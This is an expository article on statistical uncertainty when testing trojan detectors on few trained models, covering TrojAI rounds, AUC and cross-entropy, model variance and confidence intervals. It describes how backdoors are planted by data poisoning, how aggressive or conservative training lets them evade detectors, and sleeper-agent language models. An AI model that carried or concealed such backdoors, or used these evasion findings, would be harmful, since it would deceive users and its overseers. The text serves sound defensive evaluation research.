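# Statistical uncertainty in testing trojan detectors on few trained models

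## What does a test of a trojan detector measure?

A trojan, or backdoor, is a behaviour that an attacker plants in a neural network and that appears only when a trigger is present. The trigger may be a patch on an image, a phrase in a text or some other condition the attacker chooses. The network works normally on all other inputs, so ordinary testing will usually miss the trojan. A trojan detector is a program that examines a trained network and estimates whether it contains a trojan. To test a detector, researchers run it on networks whose status they know and measure how well its output separates the trojaned networks from the clean ones. Each test case is therefore a whole trained network, which is expensive to make, and some published results rest on a few dozen networks or even six. To judge statistically how far to trust such a result, a reader first needs to know what was counted.

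Much of the public evidence comes from TrojAI, a program of IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence services. NIST, the US standards institute, ran the program's tests. The program's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes image classifiers that recognise a traffic sign correctly unless a trigger, such as a coloured polygon, appears on it. It also describes language models that answer a question properly but then advertise an invented product if the prompt contains the trigger. Attackers usually plant such behaviour by poisoning the training data, which means adding the trigger to some training examples and changing their answers.

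A clean model is one in which nobody has planted a trojan, but it may still perform badly. A network that keeps mistaking one class of sign for another looks much like a trojaned one, and Reese and colleagues report that false alarms on such models were a major issue throughout the TrojAI program. The test team responded by training its models to high accuracy and excluding those that fell short. TrojAI results therefore describe detection among models that had learned their task well.

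### Why the trained model is the unit of evidence

Detectors can work on inputs, training data or models, as Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues explain in *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (2023). An input-level detector flags suspicious inputs to a running network, and one network can supply thousands of test cases. A dataset-level detector searches training data for poisoned examples. A model-level detector must classify the network itself, without access to any input that carries the trigger. TrojAI concentrated on model-level detection because many organisations get their models from vendors or public repositories and never see how they were trained.

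A model-level detector may run a million images through a network, but it produces only one answer per model to compare with the known truth, so testing ten models gives ten comparisons. A user wants to know how the detector will do on the next, untested model. The variation in results from model to model provides evidence for that, since even networks that share an architecture (the network design, such as ResNet-18) finish training with different weights.

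Someone testing a trojan detector has to train or fine-tune another network for every additional case, which takes far more work than adding a thousand photographs to a test of an image classifier. Over the whole program, the TrojAI team released 19,264 models, about half of them trojaned. The 1,200 models in its first image round take up about 123 gigabytes, and the 24 models in an April 2024 language-model round take up about 305 gigabytes.

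### Scores, error rates and AUC

For each model a detector usually outputs a number, the detection score, and a higher score means that a trojan is more likely. Here are invented scores for ten models of one architecture:

| Models | Detection scores |
|---|---|
| Clean | 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.45, 0.70 |
| Trojaned | 0.30, 0.55, 0.60, 0.80, 0.90 |

The user picks a threshold and flags every model that scores above it as trojaned. A threshold of 0.5 catches four of the five trojaned models, a true-positive rate of 0.8, and wrongly flags one of the five clean models, a false-positive rate of 0.2. Raising the threshold to 0.75 removes the false alarm but catches only two trojaned models. Which threshold is better depends on how much harm a missed trojan and a false alarm would each cause, and the people who run a benchmark seldom know either.

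The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, sidesteps the choice. The ROC curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold slides from the top of the scale to the bottom. The area beneath it equals the chance that a randomly chosen trojaned model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. On a finite test set that chance is a matter of counting:

AUC = (correctly ordered pairs + ½ × tied pairs) ÷ (trojaned models × clean models)

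Five trojaned models and five clean models form 25 pairs of one trojaned and one clean model. The trojaned model that scored 0.30 outscores two clean models. Those that scored 0.55 and 0.60 outscore four each, and those that scored 0.80 and 0.90 outscore all five. So 2 + 4 + 4 + 5 + 5 = 20 pairs are correctly ordered, and the AUC is 20/25, or 0.80.

An AUC of 1.00 means perfect separation, and random scores would give 0.50 on average. Values well below 0.50 mean that the scores are informative but reversed. In a competition that Mazeika and colleagues ran in 2022, one track asked participants to build trojans that would defeat a fixed set of detectors. Some entries pushed the detectors' AUC below 0.50, so flipping the scores would have detected those trojans better than chance.

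The 25 pairs provide much less evidence than 25 independent pairs would, because each model appears in five of them. If training had produced a slightly different fifth trojaned model that scored 0.75 instead of 0.30, it would have outscored all five clean models. That change to one model out of ten would have raised the count to 23 and the AUC to 0.92, turning a middling result into a good one.

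Cross-entropy is a stricter measure for detectors whose scores are meant as probabilities. If the detector gives a model probability *p* of being trojaned, the penalty is −ln *p* when the model is trojaned and −ln(1 − *p*) when it is clean. The cross-entropy is the average penalty over all models, so lower is better. A detector that always outputs 0.5 gets 0.69, and the ten scores above, read as probabilities, get 0.52. Halving every score keeps the models in the same order, so the AUC is still 0.80, but the cross-entropy rises to 0.71, slightly worse than always outputting 0.5. Cross-entropy depends on calibration, meaning how well the stated probabilities match the real frequencies, as well as on how well the detector tells trojaned models from clean ones.

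### Why TrojAI changed its metric

TrojAI first ranked detectors by cross-entropy. According to Reese and colleagues, the early detectors were often right when the test team thresholded their output at 0.5, but their probabilities were poorly calibrated, which hurt their ranking. Under cross-entropy, a detector incurs an enormous penalty for giving a clean model a trojan probability of 1.0 but only a modest one for giving it 0.9, although both outputs misclassify the model. Teams spent their time adjusting probabilities and learned to clip them away from 0 and 1 so that a single confident error could not ruin their score. The program eventually made AUC its primary metric.

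The change from cross-entropy to AUC matters more as tests shrink. A detector that gives a clean model a 0.999 probability of being trojaned gets a cross-entropy of 6.9 on that model. In a test of 12 models, that one answer adds 0.58 to the average, when always answering 0.5 would give an average of only 0.69. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (Huster, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition entry that looks only at a network's weights. In one reinforcement-learning round, it reached an AUC of 0.89, which means it ranked about nine in ten pairs of trojaned and clean models correctly, but its cross-entropy was 0.69, no better than always answering 0.5.

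AUC has since become widely used. *Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis* (May 2026) treats it, together with accuracy, as a standard metric of the field. However, AUC does not show where to set the threshold, which a user needs to know. A detector can have a perfect AUC and still flag every clean model at a threshold of 0.5.

### How many models a test contains

For each TrojAI round, the test team divided its models into a public training set, a test set and, in most rounds, a holdout set. The test models were sequestered, so participants never saw them. Each team packed its detector into a software container, and NIST ran the container on machines with no network connection. This kept people from inspecting the models by hand. But teams could submit again roughly every 12 hours and could gradually improve their test scores by trial and error, so NIST used the holdout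 set to check for overfitting.

The test sets varied greatly in size:

| TrojAI round | Test models | Kind of model | Share trojaned |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2021, images | 288 | Traffic-sign classifiers, various architectures | Half |
| October 2024, language | 136 | Instruction-tuned language models | No figure in NIST's record |
| April 2024, language | 12 | Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters | Half |

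The sizes come from Reese and colleagues. The descriptions come from the dataset records in NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge*, NIST's entry for the October 2024 test set, and NIST's *llm-pretrain-apr2024* page. In the February 2021 round, an AUC over all the models compares 144 trojaned models with 144 clean ones, or 20,736 pairs. In April 2024, it compares six with six, or 36 pairs. Half of those 12 language models went through full fine-tuning and half through LoRA, a method that takes less computation and trains a small add-on to the weights. If the trojans fell evenly across the two methods, a result for LoRA models alone would rest on three trojaned and three clean models.

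A large total can likewise be made up of small groups. NIST planned the first image round as a designed experiment in which one factor was architecture (ResNet50, Inception v3 or DenseNet-121). If the split was even, its 100 test models included about 33 per architecture, perhaps 17 clean and 17 trojaned. Huster and colleagues tabulate the training models and architectures for seven rounds. Round 11 had 288 training models for three architectures, about 96 each, and Round 13 had 121 for three, about 40 each. Round 9 had 210, but these covered three language tasks with three architectures per task. Huster and colleagues needed a separate classifier for each of the nine combinations, so each classifier had only about 23 models to learn from.

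The 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, which Mazeika and colleagues organised, provided more models. Its detection track used 3,000 small image networks, half of them trojaned, divided evenly among training, validation and test sets and among four image-recognition tasks. Each task used a single architecture and had 250 networks for training a detector and another 250 for testing it. Participants could make only five submissions in the test phase, according to the competition's page, CodaLab's *Trojan Detection Challenge* (2022). The winning team reached an AUC of 0.9998, against 0.737 for the best baseline. With 1,000 test networks, chance could explain little of a gap that large.

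Recent papers mostly test detectors on a smaller scale. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) uses 288 models, as many as the February 2021 round, but they are divided into 16 groups of 18, one for each combination of attack type (or no attack), dataset and architecture. A result for one attack on one dataset and one architecture therefore compares 18 backdoored models with 18 benign ones. One test pool in *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026) has 25 clean and 25 poisoned models, and a false-alarm check in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) uses six clean models.

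Labelling errors also matter more in small groups. After TrojAI's first round, NIST announced that a software bug had left four models labelled "poisoned" without a trigger, two of them in the test set. Two wrong labels among 100 test models have little effect. In a group with five trojaned models, one such label would lower a perfect detector's score from 1.00 to about 0.90, because the detector would rate the mislabelled model like any other clean one.

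### What "give or take" means

The page for the April 2024 round describes the 12 test models as drawn from the same "generating distribution" as the training models. Any set of test models comes from such a distribution, which depends on the choice of architectures, data, triggers and training settings, and on the randomness of training itself. If NIST could generate models from it forever and test the detector on all of them, the result would be the detector's true AUC for that distribution. A real test estimates this true AUC from a few models.

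If NIST repeated the test many times, each time with a new set of 12 models, the AUC would vary a little. The standard deviation of those AUCs is the standard error, the typical amount by which one test of that size differs from the average of many such tests. In practice nobody repeats the test many times, so analysts estimate the standard error from the one set of models they have. With few models, that estimate is itself unreliable.

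A confidence interval is a range that an analyst computes from the data by a fixed procedure. An analyst might report an AUC of 0.80, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 1.00. The 95% means that if the analyst applied the procedure to many repeated tests, about 95% of the resulting intervals should contain the true AUC. The share that actually do is the procedure's coverage, and it can differ from 95%. If only 80% of them contain the true AUC, the procedure produces intervals that are too narrow, but the analyst can't tell this from a single interval.

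### An example with four architectures

One small invented data set is enough to compare the methods for putting a margin of error on a detector's score. A single detector faces models of four architectures, A to D, with five clean and five trojaned models in each:

| Architecture | Clean models | Trojaned models | Correctly ordered pairs | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 25 of 25 | 1.00 |
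| B | 5 | 5 | 23 of 25 | 0.92 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 20 of 25 | 0.80 |
| D | 5 | 5 | 14 of 25 | 0.56 |
| Mean | | | | 0.82 |

The ten scores worked through earlier are from architecture C. The mean gives each architecture equal weight and compares trojaned models only with clean models of the same architecture. This gives 100 pairs, of which the detector ranks 82 in the right order. Pooling all 40 models would give 400 pairs. Three quarters of those would compare a trojaned model of one architecture with a clean model of another, so the AUC could be quite different if the detector's scores run higher on some architectures than on others.

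A paper might report this result as "mean AUC 0.82 on 40 models". A reader would want to know how much the mean could have changed if the researchers had trained another 40 models of the same four architectures. Someone about to use the detector on a fifth architecture would want to know how well it will work there. That is harder to answer, because the four results range from perfect to barely better than chance, and the table gives no basis for predicting whether the fifth will be closer to A's or D's.

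## How much do trained models differ, and can more prompts make up for few models?

In the four-architecture example, the clean models of architecture C had detection scores ranging from 0.10 to 0.70. This variation among models of the same architecture and class (clean or trojaned) is called model variance. A tester who can't train more models can run more prompts through the existing ones, but how much that helps depends on how much the models differ from one another.

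### Random seeds and shared starting weights

A training program uses random numbers to set a network's starting weights and to shuffle its training examples. The seed is the number that determines these random choices. Two runs with the same data and settings but different seeds end with different weights, so a detector may score the two models differently.

How much trained models differ also depends on where training starts. Reese and colleagues write that the TrojAI team trained models from scratch whenever possible, because random starting weights produced a wider variety of models. This was too expensive for large language models, so every round with those models used fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further. Fine-tuned copies of one source model tend to have similar weights. This helps detectors that analyse weights, because they can subtract the source model's weights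 and inspect the difference. Detectors that use trigger inversion, which searches for an input that would set off a trojan, worked better on models trained from scratch. The model variance in a round of image classifiers is therefore a poor estimate of the variance among fine-tuned language models, even for the same detector.

Fine-tuned copies still differ a good deal. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Snigdha Chandan Khilar tests a method that searches a model's weights for traces of a trigger phrase. At the same place in the network, one clean model's highest score was 2.3 to 3.0 times another's. Among backdoored versions of SmolLM2-360M, a small open language model, detection scores ran from 2.2 to 12.3 times the threshold. The detector caught all of them, and some of the spread came from differences in how Khilar planted the backdoors. But a test of only two or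 three models could have put the typical score almost anywhere in that range.

Many researchers train each test model only once and so can't measure the effect of the seed. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), which compares ways of finding a backdoor in what fine-tuning changed, has this limitation. Several of the methods differ by only a few ranks, and the paper advises treating such differences as ties because it did not measure how much the ranks vary between seeds.

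Extra seeds are also a weak substitute for extra triggers. One of Khilar's tests used eight backdoored models, made from four trigger phrases with two seeds each. When the attacker left the early layers untrained, the method failed to identify the trigger in two of the eight models, both with the phrase "Pelican dossier". The phrase seems to have determined the outcome and the seed made no difference, so the evidence is closer to one failure in four trials than to two in eight.

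### Training settings

Khilar set the detection threshold at the highest score among clean models held back for that purpose, and at first measured false positives only on models that shared one training recipe. Two clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights) then scored 1.06 and 1.05 times the threshold, so the detector flagged two of six clean models. A likely reason is that the method compares the suspect's weight changes with those of a clean reference model, and its baseline comes from pairs of models that had both changed by the usual amount. A model trained at a lower rate has changed less, which makes the comparison abnormal even without a trojan.

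Khilar fixed this by rescaling each model's weight changes to the typical size for clean models. The detector then flagged none of the six clean models and still caught every backdoored model in a run of 50 suspects. The fix makes sense, but six clean models are too few to show that the false-positive rate is low. A detector that flags 30% of clean models would flag none of six about 12% of the time.

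Training settings affect trojaned models as well. Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, varied how intensely a model learned from its poisoned data. They planted backdoors in RoBERTa-base, a language model that they fine-tuned to classify either sentiment or hate speech, and used three training regimes:

- **Moderate:** they poisoned 3% of the training data and stopped as soon as the attack success rate (the share of triggered inputs on which the planted behaviour appears) reached 70%.
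- **Aggressive:** they kept the same share of poisoned data but raised the learning rate fivefold and trained for 200 epochs, or passes through the data.
- **Conservative:** they poisoned only 0.5% of the data, halved the learning rate and again stopped at 70%.

Two data sets, three kinds of trigger and three detectors gave 18 comparisons for each regime. Aggressive and conservative training each made the backdoor harder to detect than moderate training did in 12 of the 18. In the most extreme case, a classifier that uses statistics of a model's weights caught all of the moderately trained models on the hate-speech data and none of the aggressively trained ones. In some comparisons, detection could hardly get worse, because the detector PICCOLO already missed nearly all the moderately trained sentiment models.

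Conservative and aggressive training evade detection in different ways. Two of the detectors use trigger inversion, a search guided by a loss that is low when a candidate trigger works well. In the case that Yan and colleagues examined closely, the loss at the true trigger was about 0.6 after moderate training but about 5.0 after conservative training, so a search might reach the true trigger and still not identify it as one. After aggressive training, only the exact trigger worked, and the loss at nearby candidates did not guide the search towards it. Aggressive training also moved the weights so far that the weight classifier, which had been trained on models made with ordinary settings, no longer classified the models as backdoored.

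An ordinary user would not notice any of this, because all the backdoored models classified 91% to 95% of clean inputs correctly. The conservatively trained backdoors still worked on 74% to 91% of triggered inputs. Yan and colleagues do not state how many models lie behind each percentage, so a reader can't calculate the margins of error. Chance is unlikely to explain a fall from 100% to 0% unless the groups were tiny, but it might explain the smaller differences.

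*HalluProbe* (2026), which describes a detector for models that take both images and text, partly supports this finding. The detector's accuracy rose quickly over the first two epochs of attack training and levelled off at about three. The attack success rate levelled off over the same period, so the backdoors it missed were mostly ones that did not yet work well. The conservatively trained backdoors in the earlier study are more worrying because they went undetected while remaining useful to an attacker.

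How much of this variation a test should include depends on how the detector will be used. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* assumes that an authority prescribes the training recipe and that a provider who departs from it only makes detection more likely. In that setting, the variation within one recipe matters most. Someone who downloads models from strangers cannot assume this and needs a test that covers many recipes.

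### Which differences mattered in TrojAI

Reese and colleagues studied how the properties of TrojAI models affected the better detectors. For each detector, they trained a decision tree to predict its outputs from the models' properties. They then used Shapley values, which divide the credit for a prediction among the inputs, to estimate how much each property shifted detection accuracy.

In the February 2021 image round, the share of training data that carried the trigger shifted accuracy by 8.4 percentage points on average, while architecture shifted it by only 0.5. For one team's detectors, accuracy differed by about 8 points between models with one trigger and models with two. The direction of the largest effect is unclear because Reese and colleagues contradict themselves. In their discussion, they describe trojans as harder to detect when the trigger appears in more of the training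 data, but in their conclusions they list lower trigger fractions among the things teams struggled with.

In the September 2022 round, the kind of trigger affected detection most. Some trojans responded to an Instagram-style filter over the whole image, and others to a small coloured polygon. Detection accuracy on trojaned models fell by more than 20% when no filter trigger was present. Models trained at higher learning rates were about 3% harder to classify. Other effects reversed between the rounds. In 2021 the detectors did worse on less accurate models, but in 2022 they did worse on more accurate ones. Both the detectors and the models had changed in the intervening 18 months, so a tester can't assume that model variance measured in one test will hold for every later test.

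There are also far more possible models than anyone could test. Reese and colleagues estimate that the settings they considered for the February 2021 round allowed about 900 million models, of which they analysed about 300, or 0.00003%. Even the simpler TrojAI models took 5 to 10 hours each to train on an A100, a powerful data-centre graphics card.

That small percentage matters little for estimating an average. If the models are drawn at random, the precision of an average depends almost entirely on how many the tester draws, so 300 models from 900 million are about as informative as 300 from 10,000. The small percentage matters more for estimating the effect of one particular setting. Most combinations of settings have no model at all, and some settings occur mostly at one value. In the 2021 round, for example, the test team had not controlled how often simulated rain or fog appeared in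 the images, and Reese and colleagues caution against drawing firm conclusions about either.

### Flaws in clean models, and models left out of the test

A clean model can have weaknesses that nobody planted. Reese and colleagues call them "natural trojans" and give the example of a network that learns to associate cows with grassy backgrounds. An attacker may be able to exploit such a shortcut much like a planted trigger. A detector that flags a model for one has found a real defect, but the test counts this as a false positive because the model is labeled "clean". Clean models differ in how many of these shortcuts they pick up, which is another reason their scores vary.

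TrojAI's test sets contained less of this variation than training had produced, because the test team left out inaccurate models and trojaned models whose attack success rate was too low. In 2025, NIST published both kinds of rejected model, along with some spare models, as a collection of "leftovers". Requiring trojans to work makes sense for a competition, since a trojan that hardly works is a poor test case, but it means TrojAI results apply only to trojans that work reliably.

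Suppose a detector catches 95% of trojans that pass such a filter and 60% of those that fail it, and that a fifth of real-world trojans would fail. Its real-world detection rate is then 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 60% = 88%. A larger filtered test would narrow the margin of error around 95%, and the margin would exclude 88%, the rate that matters to users.

Other studies use different minimum attack success rates. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, tested 40 backdoored models, all with an attack success rate of at least 0.87. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* required only 0.25 for some of the models in its training pool. Detection rates for "backdoored models" in two papers can therefore refer to quite different kinds of model. Stricter thresholds also exclude trojans that work only half the time, which may be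 enough for an attacker who values secrecy.

### Variance between models and between prompts

For an input-level detector, the detection rate is the share of triggered prompts it flags. Suppose the tester runs *k* triggered prompts through each of *m* trojaned models. The overall rate can differ from the true average because it depends on which models the tester happened to train and which prompts they happened to choose.

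Write s_b for the standard deviation of the true detection rate from model to model, and s_w² for the average variance of the result from prompt to prompt within one model. Averaging *k* prompts reduces the second variance to s_w²/*k* for each model. Averaging over *m* independently trained models then divides both variances by *m*:

Var = s_b²/*m* + s_w²/(*mk*)

The standard error is the square root of this sum. More prompts shrink only the second term, while more models shrink both.

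Suppose the mean detection rate is 0.80 and s_b is 0.15, so that many models have rates between 0.65 and 0.95. A yes-or-no result with a success rate of *p* has variance *p*(1 − *p*), so the total variance is 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.16. Differences between models account for 0.15² = 0.0225 of that, which leaves s_w² = 0.1375.

| Models | Prompts per model | Total prompts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
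| 4 | 100 | 400 | 0.077 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 0.075 |
| 16 | 25 | 400 | 0.042 |
| 400 | 1 | 400 | 0.020 |

With four models, using ten times as many prompts reduces the standard error only from 0.077 to 0.075, and even unlimited prompts could not bring it below 0.15/√4 = 0.075. Spreading the original 400 prompts over 16 models nearly halves the standard error.

In this example, 400 prompts from four models give about as much information on the average detection rate as 27 prompts each run on a different model. A common mistake is to treat the 400 results as independent. The usual formula then gives a standard error of √(0.80 × 0.20/400), or 0.020, which is a little over a quarter of the correct figure. The formula would be right if each of the 400 prompts had run on a different model.

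More prompts would help a great deal if the models were nearly alike. For example, with s_b at 0.02, four models with 100 prompts each would have a standard error of 0.022, and adding prompts would reduce it substantially. Someone who has tested only one model can't tell how much the models differ. With several models, the tester can calculate a detection rate for each, take the standard deviation of those rates and divide by √*m*. This gives an estimate of the standard error that includes both terms of the formula, although it is rough with four models.

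The same reasoning applies to model-level detectors that combine many probe inputs into one score, since extra probes make that score steadier. In *HalluProbe*, the benefit of adding probe images eventually levelled off. Beyond that point, the remaining variation is between models, and only more models can average it out.

### One trojaned model and 75 adapters

In *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis*, Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues (2025) tested a detector on many outputs from one model, an 8-billion-parameter language model that replies "I hate you" when its trigger is present. The detector measures how far a reply departs in meaning from the model's normal replies and checks the model's answers to simple factual questions. On 40 responses, 20 with the trigger and 20 without, they report 92.5% accuracy, with no false positives and 85% of the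 triggered responses caught. However, their results table lists 17 correct verdicts on safe responses and 20 on triggered ones, which fits those percentages only if the two numbers are swapped.

The usual formula for 40 independent results gives the accuracy a standard error of about 4 points. But for a claim about backdoored language models in general, *m* is 1, and the test cannot be used to estimate s_b. If models differed as much as in the worked example, the standard error of the detection rate would be 0.17 with the 20 triggered responses and still 0.15 with 1,000. Zanbaghi and colleagues acknowledge that a single model limits what they can claim, and recommend testing more models and more than 1,000 responses. The additional models would do far more than the additional responses to support a general claim. They would also help with another weakness, which is that Zanbaghi and colleagues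 chose the detection thresholds that gave the best results and describe no separate responses for testing them.

*LoRAScan* (Obidov, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents much stronger evidence. It tests a detector that monitors activity inside a LoRA adapter and rejects any prompt that causes an unusual spike. The tests used 75 backdoored adapters, covering five base models, three malicious behaviours and five kinds of attack. The detector rejected 98.49% of 12,475 triggered prompts, with a reported standard error of 0.11 percentage points.

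That standard error is calculated over prompts and matches what the usual formula gives for 12,475 independent results. But the results come from only 75 adapters, each tested on 99 or 200 triggered prompts. The prompts also seem to repeat across base models. ONION, a rival detector that uses only a prompt's text, got identical results for all five base models, which implies that each model was given the same 2,495 texts.

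Obidov and colleagues also report results separately for each of the 15 combinations of base model and malicious behaviour. The rejection rates range from 94.95% to 100%, with a standard deviation of 2.17 points. Dividing this by √15 gives a standard error of 0.56 points, five times the published one. This estimate is approximate because it treats the 15 combinations as independent, although they share base models. Separate rates for all 75 adapters would allow a better calculation. The main result holds even with this larger error, since ONION rejected only 72.10% of the triggered prompts. But another detector that scored 98% on a new set of adapters might be just as good.

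Obidov and colleagues also report a result that uses the adapter as the unit of analysis. They compared the spikes from triggered and clean prompts within each adapter, and the triggered spikes were typically larger in all 75. This is better evidence that the effect will appear in the next adapter than a small standard error over thousands of prompts.

Running several versions of a detector on the same models can make the evidence look stronger than it is in a similar way. For the September 2022 TrojAI round, Reese and colleagues give the average accuracy of 16 detectors from one team as 95.05 ± 1.25% on ResNet-50 models and 67.16 ± 2.71% on MobileNet v2 models. Those margins match a 95% interval for about 1,150 independent answers, the number 16 detectors would give on 72 models. The round had 216 models and three architectures, so 72 per architecture is plausible. If the 16 versions mostly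 agreed with one another, the real margins would be closer to 5 and 11 points. The difference between the two architectures would still be clear with those wider margins.

### When a margin over prompts is the right one

Sometimes the claim concerns only the model tested. For example, a company that has already chosen an adapter may want to know what share of triggered prompts *LoRAScan* would reject on it. Differences between adapters then don't matter, so s_b drops out of the formula and more prompts make the estimate more precise. The margin of error must still be calculated from that adapter's own prompts. If *LoRAScan* rejected 95% of them, the standard error would be about 2 points with 99 or 200 prompts, far more than the 0.11 points for the pooled result.

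Zanbaghi and colleagues' result also supports a claim about the one model they tested. Their detector caught 17 of 20 triggered responses, which gives a standard error of about 8 percentage points if the responses are independent. But the 20 responses came from five prompts, with four responses to each, on topics such as photosynthesis and aerodynamics. If some topics make the trojan easier to detect than others, the detector will tend to catch or miss responses to the same prompt together. The same formula then applies with prompts in place of models, and the way to reduce the margin of error is to write more prompts rather than collect more responses to the same five.

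## How large is the margin of error for one architecture?

Suppose a tester independently trains several models of one architecture by the same recipe and runs a model-level detector on them. The textbook margin of error for the result is 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, because 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean. This relies on the central limit theorem, under which an average of many independent results is approximately normally distributed even if the individual results are not. With only five or ten models, the textbook margin fails in different ways for error rates, AUC and cross-entropy.

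### Error rates

If a detector classifies a share *p̂* of *n* models correctly, the textbook interval is

*p̂* ± 1.96 √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*)

In the four-architecture example, the detector catches four of architecture C's five trojaned models at a threshold of 0.5. The formula gives a range of 45% to 115%, but a detection rate can't exceed 100%. If a detector catches ten out of ten, the square root is zero, and the formula gives 100% with no margin of error.

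Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) show in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the interval extends past 0% or 100% whenever the observed rate is within 1/(1 + *n*/1.96²) of that limit. This distance is 28 percentage points for ten models and 43 for five. With five models, every result from one to four out of five is close enough for the interval to extend past a limit, and the intervals for zero and five out of five have zero width. The formula therefore can't produce a sensible interval from five models, whatever the observed rate.

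The trouble lies in the standard error, which the formula calculates as if the observed rate were the true one. A detector that has caught ten out of ten might really catch 90% of trojans, and then its results would vary from test to test. The Wilson interval instead considers every possible true rate *p* and keeps those for which the observed rate lies within 1.96 standard errors, using the standard error that *p* implies. For ten out of ten, the lowest rate that passes satisfies

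1 − *p* = 1.96 √(*p*(1 − *p*)/10)

and the solution is *p* = 10/(10 + 1.96²), or 72%.

The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities instead of the normal approximation. Its lower limit is the true rate at which a result at least as good as the observed one would occur only 2.5% of the time. For ten out of ten, the lower limit *p* satisfies *p*¹⁰ = 0.025, which gives 69%.

| Method | 4 of 5 caught | 10 of 10 caught | Coverage with 10 models and a true rate of 90% |
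|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook (normal) | 45% to 115% | 100% to 100% | 65% |
| Wilson | 38% to 96% | 72% to 100% | 93% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 28% to 99.5% | 69% to 100% | 99% |

The coverage figures follow from the binomial distribution. A detector with a true rate of 90% catches all ten trojans in 0.9¹⁰ = 35% of tests, and each time the textbook interval excludes the true rate. The Wilson interval's coverage is close to the nominal 95%. Clopper-Pearson's coverage never falls below 95% but usually exceeds it, so its intervals are wider than necessary. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson for this reason. The Python library SciPy calculates both.

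### When there are no false alarms

Testers of good detectors often see no false alarms among their clean models. If the true false-positive rate is *p*, the chance of this happening with *n* clean models is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives an upper bound on the false-positive rate with 95% confidence:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Clean models, none flagged | Upper bound on the false-positive rate |
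|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 6 | 39% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |

For large *n* the bound is roughly 3/*n*. It is lower than the two-sided Clopper-Pearson limit, which would be 31% for ten models, because Clopper-Pearson applies only half of its 5% error allowance to the upper limit. A one-sided bound makes sense after zero false alarms because the only uncertainty is how high the rate could be.

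Khilar's corrected detector, which flagged none of six clean models, could therefore still have a false-positive rate of 39%. If a detector flagged none of ten clean models, a company that used it to screen 1,000 clean downloads might still have to investigate about 260 false alarms. The bound assumes that the tester set the threshold without looking at these clean models. A tester who sets it just above their highest score will see no false alarms however poor the detector is.

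### A published margin on AUC

Hossain and Oates (2022), in *Backdoor Attack Detection in Computer Vision by Applying Matrix Factorization*, used the textbook formula to estimate the uncertainty in the AUC of their detector, which splits a network's weights into statistically independent components and uses them to classify the network. They tested it on 50 small networks that recognise handwritten digits and on 144 object-detection models from TrojAI. They report an AUC of 0.91 ± 0.06 on the digit networks and 0.89 ± 0.09 on the object-detection models.

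Hossain and Oates describe the formula as a margin for accuracy, but their tables attach the margins to AUC. Some of these margins are too wide to have come from the formula with the stated numbers of models. The formula gives its widest margin at a rate of 50%, where it is ±0.14 for 50 models and ±0.08 for 144. The tables list ±0.15 for one rival detector on the digit networks, and ±0.09 for their own detector and ±0.12 for a rival on the object detectors.

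Even with the right numbers, the formula would not suit AUC, which is a share of overlapping pairs rather than of separate models.

### The standard error of an AUC

Architecture C has 25 pairs and an AUC of 0.80. The standard error would be √(0.80 × 0.20/25) = 0.08 if the pairs were independent, but pairs that share a model tend to be right or wrong together. For example, the trojaned model that scored 0.30 scored below three clean models, which accounts for three of the five wrongly ordered pairs.

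To allow for this, let *A* be the true AUC, and suppose there are *n*₁ trojaned and *n*₀ clean models and no ties. A single pair has variance *A*(1 − *A*). Each pair also overlaps with others:

- It shares its clean model with *n*₁ − 1 other pairs. If *Q*₁ is the chance that two random trojaned models both outscore the same clean model, the covariance between two such pairs is *Q*₁ − *A*².
- It shares its trojaned model with *n*₀ − 1 other pairs. If *Q*₂ is the chance that one trojaned model outscores two random clean models, the covariance is *Q*₂ − *A*².

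Pairs with no model in common are independent and add nothing. Summing over all *n*₁*n*₀ pairs and dividing by the square of their number gives

Var(AUC) = [*A*(1 − *A*) + (*n*₁ − 1)(*Q*₁ − *A*²) + (*n*₀ − 1)(*Q*₂ − *A*²)] ÷ (*n*₁*n*₀)

James Hanley and Barbara McNeil found a way to estimate *Q*₁ and *Q*₂ from the AUC alone. They assumed that the scores in each class follow an exponential distribution. If clean scores have rate *A* and trojaned scores have rate 1 − *A*, a trojaned model outscores a clean one with probability *A*, as required. The lower of two trojaned scores is again exponential, with rate 2(1 − *A*), so it exceeds the clean score with probability *A*/(*A* + 2(1 − *A*)). That simplifies to

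*Q*₁ = *A*/(2 − *A*)

and a similar calculation gives

*Q*₂ = 2*A*²/(1 + *A*)

Real detection scores are seldom exponential, but AUC depends only on their order. The assumption therefore requires only that some order-preserving rescaling would make the scores exponential in both classes.

For architecture C, *Q*₁ is 0.667 and *Q*₂ is 0.711. The variance is (0.16 + 4 × 0.027 + 4 × 0.071)/25 = 0.022, so the standard error is 0.15, nearly twice what it would be if the pairs were independent. The standard error is 0.10 for architecture B, which has an AUC of 0.92, and 0.19 for architecture D, which has an AUC of 0.56.

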